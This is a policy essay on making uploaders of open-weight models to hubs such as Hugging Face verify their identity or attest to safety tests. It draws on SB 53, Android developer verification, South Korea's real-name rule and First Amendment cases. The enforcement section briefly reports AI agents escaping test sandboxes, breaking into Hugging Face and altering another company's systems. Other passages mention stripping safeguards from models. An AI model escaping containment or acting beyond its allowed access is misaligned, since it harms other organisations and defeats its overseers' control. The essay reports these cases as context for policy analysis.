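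The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight". A false statement about how well a model helps a human hacker therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although help for hackers is the danger that most concerned people about GLM-5.3's derivatives.

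The fines are small for the companies they cover. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, under California's definition of a large developer. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exception is sensible, and a duty on uploaders would need one too.

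New York's law will also require a large developer to file a statement giving its name, addresses, main owners and contacts for officials. A developer that files nothing, or fails to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. This is the closest these laws come to requiring a signed declaration of identity, but it applies to large developers, whose identities are already known.

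In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, defined for example by annual research spending, instead of particular models. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop such systems. They share NTIA's doubts about size thresholds, citing o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but beat many larger models at coding.

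Their argument works well for the risks of developing a new model, but less well once the weights are public. A person who strips the safeguards from a capable model gets an ability that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars, so no threshold based on that person's own spending will cover them.

A reader commenting on the blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that a ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. If hubs penalized false answers, uploaders could similarly avoid the penalty by declaring every model "not tested". A hub can accept that answer if it runs its own tests.

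### Enforcement against developers so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

California's AI law was of little help when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an intrusion Hugging Face detected itself. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report an incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm.

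California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not have. Florida had already accused OpenAI of deceptive trade practices in a wider suit about ChatGPT, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports.

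These cases concern closed models and a rich company, but in the Californian one officials struggled to learn what had happened even though they knew who the defendant was and where to find it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports the accusation that the company withheld details of the full range of incidents. A regulator could check a claim about an open-weight model's behaviour without the uploader's cooperation, but not a claim such as "we made no other runs".

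General consumer law might apply to some uploaders. Someone who lies about a model they sell, or uses a false safety score to win customers, looks much like any other business that lies about a product. A hobbyist who gives a model away would be harder to sue, because California's unfair-competition law mainly concerns business practices. Suing hobbyists would also be an odd use of an attorney general's time. A state that wanted to punish false statements by ordinary uploaders would probably need a new law, and the hub would still have to know who the uploaders were.

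### The US voluntary review

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review of advanced AI models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against a possible crackdown on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks exempting them from review went too far.

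The exclusion applied in mid-August, but the programme is secretive and it isn't publicly clear whether it still does. If it does, a hub can't ask an uploader for the result of a federal review, and would have to rely on tests by the developer or by outsiders.

MacCarthy rejects the usual argument for excluding open models from review, which is that reviewing their safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to leave closed models out. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of a newer version, and he sees no sense in testing it less rigorously.

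His reply on safeguards is only partly convincing, since a closed model's developer can at least watch for abuse and cut off users. But a reviewer can test an open model with its safeguards removed. From that test, a hub would learn how dangerous the derivatives could become, which is more useful for deciding whether to host the model than the original's refusal rate.

### Uploaders abroad and copies elsewhere

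A US court has little power over an uploader in a country that won't cooperate. It has much more over Hugging Face, which has an office in Brooklyn and can delete a model wherever its uploader lives. A duty placed on hubs therefore reaches foreign uploaders better than a duty placed on the uploaders themselves. But that duty doesn't reach ModelScope, a Chinese hub, unless the Chinese government also wants it enforced.

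MacCarthy thinks governments could enforce a ban on a dangerous open model. He argues that people would need to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers, and that US law covers the main companies that offer either. He accepts that offshore hubs would remain and wants an agreement with China to deal with them. He also quotes Tony Peng, an AI reporter who disagrees. Peng says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers.

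People can share weights by torrent without any platform, and a compressed model may run on a laptop, but large models can be expensive to distribute. At a low price of one cent per gigabyte, hosting the 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B on a private website would cost $23 per download, or $23,000 for a thousand. A 30-gigabyte model would cost 30 cents per download. Torrents spread the cost among downloaders, but they depend on enough people staying online to share such large files. A ban would therefore hinder the spread of the largest models more than that of small or heavily compressed ones.

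The best evidence of displacement between hubs comes from Civitai's ban on models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. 404 Media later found over 5,000 of Civitai's banned models on Hugging Face.

If the two counts are roughly comparable, about one model in seven reappeared there. This estimate is shaky because the researchers and the journalists may have counted different things, and users could have put other copies on sites that nobody searched. It also covers only one organised effort. Still, 5,000 models is a lot to reappear on a hub whose policy prohibits non-consensual sexual content, and they reappeared because that hub did not enforce a rule that the other hub did.

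No study appears to have measured how many downloads the re-uploaded models received. That matters more than how many models were re-uploaded, because a model loses its reviews, links and place in search results when it moves. The ban worked fairly well if the copies got a tenth of the original downloads, but if they got most of them, Civitai achieved little beyond cleaning up its own site. Hugging Face could count the copies' downloads from its own logs.

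Evidence from apps is less encouraging. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* describes the closure of MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing fake sexual images, as progress in limiting their spread, but finds that the images are as easy to make as ever. One app, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October 2025. These apps are commercial services with income to protect, so they have more reason to keep operating through a crackdown than a hobbyist who has posted a model.

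People who favour imperfect enforcement are mostly thinking of casual users. Many of those who typed requests into AI Forensics' Spaces would probably not install software and search a torrent site to do the same thing. Cutting off easy access should reduce the harm casual users do, and may also stop inexperienced hackers from trying a tool they would otherwise have found by accident. Skilled criminal groups and foreign intelligence services will still get the weights.

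Opponents worry that uploads that move from Hugging Face to private servers or invitation-only channels will be harder to monitor. Researchers could count the models tagged as having no safeguards on Hugging Face, and moderators could read their descriptions. Nobody outside a private server or invitation-only channel can count the models there, test them or warn downloaders, and the uploader has no reason to make any statement. The people most likely to move are also those whose models a government would most like to know about.

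Fewer honest uploaders would leave if the duty were easy to meet. Someone who can answer "not tested" on a short form would have little reason to go elsewhere. A passport check would deter more people, including those with nothing to hide. Hubs could also discourage moving to another hub by sharing the hashes of models they had removed for false statements. This would catch only exact copies, but most people in a hurry would probably re-upload an exact copy.

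## What would pseudonymous contributors lose?

A company that already publishes models under its own name loses little from a passport check. Pseudonymous contributors, who publish under a lasting name that the public can't connect to their legal identity, could lose much more. Nobody appears to have counted them. The closest measurements are of individuals, many of whom use their real names.

### What individuals contribute

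*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Models from individual users' accounts made up 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69% to 37%. Volunteer communities' share rose from near zero to almost 10%.

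The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table, apparently from the same project, with a much lower figure for users, 13.9% of the 2025 downloads of models less than a year old. Longpre and colleagues mention two things that might explain the gap. Their public dashboard uses less precise download counts than their paper, and an analyst can credit a derivative's downloads either to the person who made it or to the developer of the base model. Individuals' share is therefore somewhere between a seventh and two-fifths, depending on the method.

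These are shares of downloads. There seems to be no comparable figure for uploads, and it would probably exaggerate what individuals contribute, because more than half of the models on Hugging Face had hardly any users. Only 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models passed the 200-download filter, and those accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Hugging Face (2026) describes what individuals and small groups mostly do, which is to quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's base models.

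An individual account isn't necessarily pseudonymous. The user "lllyasviel" accounts for 4.7% of all downloads in the study's all-time ranking. The name looks like a pseudonym, but its owner, Lvmin Zhang, publishes research papers under his legal name. An organisation's account, meanwhile, can belong to volunteers who know each other only by nickname. The download figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much pseudonymous contributors do.

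### A pseudonymous discovery

Pseudonymous contributors have produced research that large companies later used. In 2023 two of them worked out how to make language models handle longer texts.

Meta trained its first LLaMA models on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and they broke down on anything longer. In June 2023 someone using the name kaiokendev published a blog post and a fine-tuned model called SuperHOT, which could handle 8,192 tokens.

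LLaMA represents the position of each token by rotating pairs of numbers. At position *m*, pair number *i* turns through the angle

*m* × 10,000^(−2*i*/*d*)

where *d* is the count of numbers being rotated. Beyond position 2,048, some pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. Kaiokendev divided every position by four, so that position 8,192 had the same angles as position 2,048. Researchers at Meta published the same idea within days and acknowledged kaiokendev's post as concurrent work.

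Dividing every position by four has a drawback. The fastest-turning pairs help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart, and the division squeezes their angles together. Later that month someone called bloc97 posted an alternative on Reddit, which was to replace the 10,000 in the formula with

10,000 × *s*^(*d*/(*d* − 2))

where *s* is the factor by which the text gets longer. The fastest pair then turns exactly as before, the slowest turns *s* times more slowly, and the rest fall in between. With *s* = 4 and *d* = 128, the new number is about 40,900. The change worked on LLaMA without any further training and with little loss of quality.

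That August the paper *YaRN*, by Peng, Quesnelle, Fan and Shippole, credited kaiokendev, gave a full account of bloc97's methods and improved on them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used YaRN to extend its V3 model's context window to 128,000 tokens.

The case is good evidence that pseudonymous contributors can do valuable work, but weaker evidence against identity checks for capable models. Bloc97's contribution was a Reddit post with a few lines of code, which a duty on model uploads would not have covered. SuperHOT was an upload, but it altered a model that would not be considered capable today. Someone who wanted to try a similar idea on a model as strong as GLM-5.3 could still publish the method under a pseudonym, but to publish a working example they would have to pass the check or persuade a verified person to upload it.

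### Reasons for a pseudonym

| Reason | Example | How far it helps if the hub keeps the legal name private |
|---|---|---|
| Employer rules | An engineer whose contract restricts side projects | Helps unless the name leaks or the employer gets a court order |
| Harassment | A researcher whose work attracts threats | Helps unless the name leaks |
| State pressure | The author of a tool for getting round censorship | Helps little if that state can make the hub hand over the name |
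| Privacy | Someone who trains models to write adult fiction | Helps unless the name leaks |

These reasons don't all deserve the same protection. An engineer who is breaking a valid contract has a weaker claim than someone who could go to prison. But a hub can't easily tell them apart without asking for the information they want to keep private.

State pressure is the hardest to deal with, and it isn't confined to authoritarian countries. CommonsWare's *Uncomfortable Questions About Android Developer Verification* (2025) cites ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. Its developer used his own name, and US officials talked publicly about prosecuting him. CommonsWare asked how Google would treat a developer who wanted to make a similar Android app without taking that risk.

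Signing a statement can expose a pseudonymous uploader even if their account is unverified. Sigstore's certificates usually include the signer's email address, which stays in its public log. An uploader who signs in with a personal address could permanently link their pseudonym to their real name. A hub that requires signatures should therefore warn uploaders to use a separate address or sign with their hub account name instead.

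### Android developer verification

The best current example of compulsory identification for people who publish software comes from phone apps. In August 2025, Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps normally on certified Android devices, which are those that come with Google's services. F-Droid puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

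Google already verified developers in its own shop, Google Play. The new rule also covers apps that people "sideload", or install from elsewhere, such as the developer's website. Developers must provide government identification and pay $25, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). Nextcloud (2026), a software company that opposes the programme, adds that developers must accept Google's terms, list their apps' identifiers and provide evidence of the private key they use to sign their apps.

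Google's main argument is that anonymity lets banned developers return. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025), an announcement from Google's head of product management for Android app safety, describes a common scam in Southeast Asia. A scammer calls, claims that the victim's bank account is in danger, and talks them into sideloading a "verification app". The app intercepts the bank's security codes, and the scammer empties the account. Google can block the app, but the scammer can make another one immediately. Requiring a real identity each time would make this slower and more expensive.

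The argument is the same as the one for keeping banned uploaders off a hub, but Google's published evidence for it is weak. Forsythe (2026), in a later post also titled *Android developer verification*, reported that an analysis had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Google Play both verifies developers and scans apps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to identity checks. Scammers may also prefer sideloading for other reasons.

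F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps, objected on practical grounds as well as on principle. It distributes software by many independent authors and said it couldn't force them to register with Google. It also said it couldn't register the apps itself, because that would in effect take exclusive distribution rights away from the authors. It predicted that the rule would end F-Droid. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports an F-Droid board member's warning that the rule would create a "choke point".

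The digital rights group EFF argued that some developers don't use the name on their identity documents and others have good reason not to give it to any company. It expected these developers to stop writing Android apps. It also warned that governments would demand access to any database of developers that Google built.

In February 2026, 41 organisations signed an open letter, which Nextcloud published in full. They argued that Android's existing protections were sufficient and that Google had presented no evidence to the contrary. They said that some people would struggle to register, including volunteers, activists in countries that criminalise their work, and developers whom Google can't accept because of sanctions. The last group could include people who are willing to show a passport. An American hub that had to verify its uploaders might have to turn away the same people.

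Google made two concessions. First, students and hobbyists can open a free account with only an email address and no government ID, and share apps with a limited number of devices. *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the limit is now 50, up from 20 when Google described these accounts in March. Second, experienced users can still install unregistered apps, either from a computer with a developer's tool or through an "advanced flow" on the phone. The advanced flow includes a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The wait makes sense as a defense against the telephone scam, because a caller can't easily keep someone frightened for a whole day.

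Enforcement began in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, but only in seven participating app stores, including Google Play and those of several phone makers. Google plans to start the worldwide rollout in January 2027 and extend it over several months to all sources, including sideloaded apps and open-source stores. The rule has therefore barely affected the developers who objected most strongly so far.

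Pogorelec reports that developers have registered millions of apps, which account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Most widely used apps therefore have developers willing to identify themselves, but the figure doesn't measure how many developers refused, because an app with 200 users barely affects a share of installs. In June, Forsythe (2026) claimed only that registered apps accounted for "a large majority" of installs from outside Google Play.

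Google doesn't appear to have published any malware figures since enforcement began. F-Droid is still operating. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reported a complete rewrite of its app a few days before the deadline. But the rule doesn't yet apply to F-Droid's own store, so this is weak evidence of whether the project will survive it.

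Google's concessions would be hard to copy on a model hub. Google controls software on the phone, so it can limit an unverified developer's app to 50 authorised devices and delay installation elsewhere. A hub has no such control over the computers that run a model. It could let an unverified uploader share a capable model privately with a few named people, but any of them could pass it on. A 24-hour wait would also not stop someone who wants to download a dangerous model.

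F-Droid's practical problem would be easier to avoid if a hub placed the duty on whoever uploads the files. A group that compresses other people's models could then verify one of its own members, and the original authors wouldn't need to register.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea's experience with online comments provides older but more complete evidence. From July 2007, Koreans had to verify their identity before posting on websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Most sites still let people post under a nickname, as Chinese services generally do.

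In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim collected about two million posts from a political forum that used nicknames. They searched for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, and compared the 60 days before and after the law took effect with the same period a year earlier.

| Share of posts on the nickname forum | 2007, before the law | 2007, after the law | 2006, first period | 2006, second period |
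|---|---|---|---|---|
| With swear words | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| With slanderous expressions | 31.2% | about 28% | 29.2% | 33.5% |

Cho and Kim report that 22.7% of posts contained slander after the law, but the share calculated from their post counts is about 28%, so the fall was probably closer to three percentage points than eight. Both kinds of abuse had increased over the same weeks of 2006, so the law may have reduced abuse by more than the raw falls. On a newspaper's forum where people already posted under their real names, the share of posts with swear words stayed at 4.7%.

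It is less clear who changed their behaviour. In the totals, most of the improvement came from people who posted often. But among the individuals Cho and Kim tracked who had used swear words before the law took effect, occasional posters became less likely to swear again and frequent posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may have come from a change in who posted, rather than from the same people behaving better.

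The effect on participation was mixed too. In the first three weeks, daily posts on the nickname forum fell 16%, from 462 to 388, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months, both posts and participants rose sharply, probably because of political events. These totals can't show whether people with unpopular opinions went quiet, which is what critics of the law feared most.

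Poynter (2012) relays a report that South Korea's communications regulator found a much smaller benefit, with the policy reducing malicious comments by only 0.9%. The studies probably covered different sites and defined abuse differently. Together, they suggest that making people traceable improved behaviour slightly or moderately.

The law also led websites to collect data that thieves wanted. In 2011 hackers reportedly stole the details of 35 million South Koreans, equivalent to about 70% of the population, from SK Communications. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* notes that the real-name rule made the breach worse.

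In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The eight judges reasoned that it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment (Lee, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, 2012). In January 2021 the court struck down a separate rule for election periods (Election Judgments, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021).

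A false safety statement isn't much like an insult, so these percentages don't predict how uploaders would behave. People often swear on impulse, and knowing they can be traced may stop them, but an uploader who invents a test result has usually had time to consider the risk. The Korean rule also applied to anyone who wanted to comment on a popular site, whereas a duty limited to capable models would affect far fewer people.

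### If only capable models are covered

Supporters of identity checks can reply, largely correctly, that a high threshold would exempt nearly all pseudonymous contributors. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which is far too small to give serious help with a major cyberattack. Most models above such a threshold come from named companies such as Zhipu AI.

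But this means the duty would fall mainly on people who modify those companies' models, and nobody seems to have counted them. Hugging Face could count them, at least for derivatives that declare their base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* shows that the data exist, since it mapped 1.86 million models into family trees of parents and derivatives.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten model families count as capable and each has 2,000 derivatives. The duty would then cover 20,000 models, less than 1% of the 3 million on Hugging Face. If each uploader had published four of them, the duty would apply to 5,000 people. If half of those people used pseudonyms, 2,500 would have to show identification or stop publishing capable models on the hub.

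Pseudonymous contributors' work varies a lot in value. Compressed copies are probably the most useful, because they let people without expensive hardware run a strong model. They are also the easiest to replace. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, a group that repackages models, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A group that large could presumably find one member willing to be verified, and it could take over making popular compressed copies when pseudonymous uploaders left.

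Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. A model that handles a minority language or a rare medical specialty may exist only because one person cared enough to train it. Identity verification could also discourage research on safeguards, since someone who discovers that a company's safeguards fail after ten minutes of further training may not want that company to know who they are. They could still publish the finding without the altered weights, which would usually be more responsible for a capable model.

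The most harmful derivatives are capable models that uploaders have stripped of safeguards and advertised for attacks, like those from the pseudonymous GLM-5.3 uploader. An identity check would probably deter some of these uploaders, but not everyone who removes safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, for instance, already develops his removal tool under his own name. If the hub allows models without safeguards, a verified person can keep publishing them.

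Requiring identity checks for every derivative of a capable model would put the same burden on a translator, someone compressing files and someone advertising an attack tool. A hub could require fewer checks by testing derivatives first. It can verify a faithful compression by repeating it, so knowing the uploader's name adds little. The hub could reserve identity checks for people whose models prove more dangerous than the original, or who have already made a false statement. Credentials that hide the uploader's name would further reduce what pseudonymous contributors lose, if a suitable issuer existed.

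The threshold will also cover more people over time unless someone revises it. Small models keep improving, so an ability that now requires a very large model may be available in one that runs on a laptop in a year or two. A threshold based on ability would then include models that thousands of hobbyists modify. There would be good reason to include them, because the danger would be just as real, but supporters could no longer promise that the duty affects only a few people.

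Some people below the threshold may also stop publishing if they can't tell whether the rule applies to them. A hub could prevent most of this by keeping a public list of covered base models and telling uploaders, before they upload, whether their model descends from one.

### Constitutional objections in the United States

An American law that required uploaders to identify themselves or make attestations would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The most obvious precedent on anonymity is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. The Supreme Court ruled for her. It held that authors may generally choose to stay anonymous, and that Ohio's ban was much too broad a way to prevent fraud,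 since the state already had laws against false statements.

An uploader could similarly argue that the government should punish false attestations and leave truthful pseudonymous uploaders alone. The government's best answer is that it can't punish a false attestation if it can't find the person who made it. It could also point out that McIntyre's leaflets about a local vote were political speech, which courts protect most strongly, whereas a model's weights can help someone break into a hospital's computers.

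The government would probably stress that the hub could keep the name private. *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999) gives this argument some support. Colorado required people who collected petition signatures to wear name badges and to file signed statements with their names and addresses. The Supreme Court struck down the badges, which exposed people to harassment while they were speaking, but treated the filed statements as a more acceptable way to deter fraud.

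Confidentiality isn't always enough. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately report their major donors to the attorney general. The state had accidentally published many of these reports and had seldom used them to start investigations. A government that collected uploaders' names but didn't use them for enforcement would be open to the same criticism.

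A more recent case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), helps the government. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The court accepted that the checks burdened adults' speech, but applied a less demanding test because it saw the burden as incidental to keeping such material from children. The case concerned readers rather than publishers and relied on a long-standing power to protect minors, so it may not extend to people who upload models.

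The speech argument works only if publishing weights counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding precedent.

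Two other appeals court rulings are still good law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

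It is unclear how these cases apply to weights. The *Bernstein* panel relied on the fact that programmers write and read source code, and it left open the status of code that only machines can read. People don't write weights by hand and can't read billions of them as an argument, so the government would argue that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay. An uploader could answer that researchers study and alter weights to learn from them, and that choosing training data to produce a particular kind of model involves expressive decisions. The argument about training data is stronger for a model trained to write in a certain poet's style than for a compressed copy of an existing model.

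A required attestation raises a separate objection, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments can usually require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. This rule might apply to a company that sells services based on its model, if the company has to state which tests it ran and the scores. A hobbyist who gives a model away isn't advertising anything, so a court might apply a much stricter standard.

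An attestation form would be easier to defend in court if it asked only for facts and accepted "not tested" as an answer. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought this forced the companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. "This model is safe to release" is closer to an opinion than "the model solved 31 of 400 tasks", which is a fact.

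No appeals court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech, or how strictly judges should review a law that regulates it. The answer could differ between a company's base model, a hobbyist's fine-tuned version and a compressed copy. Requiring a check before publication may face closer review than imposing a penalty afterwards, because American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. The government would reply that an identity check involves no judgement about the content, but a rule that applies only to models with certain abilities does depend on what the uploader is publishing.

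Contributors outside the United States would have the weakest First Amendment claim, although some of them have the most to fear from being identified. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An Iranian developer would probably have to rely on an American hub or American downloaders to sue, arguing that the law restricts what the hub can publish or what the downloaders can receive.

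Hugging Face could still require identification under its own rules, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not private companies. To raise a constitutional objection, a contributor would have to show that the government had coerced Hugging Face into requiring it.
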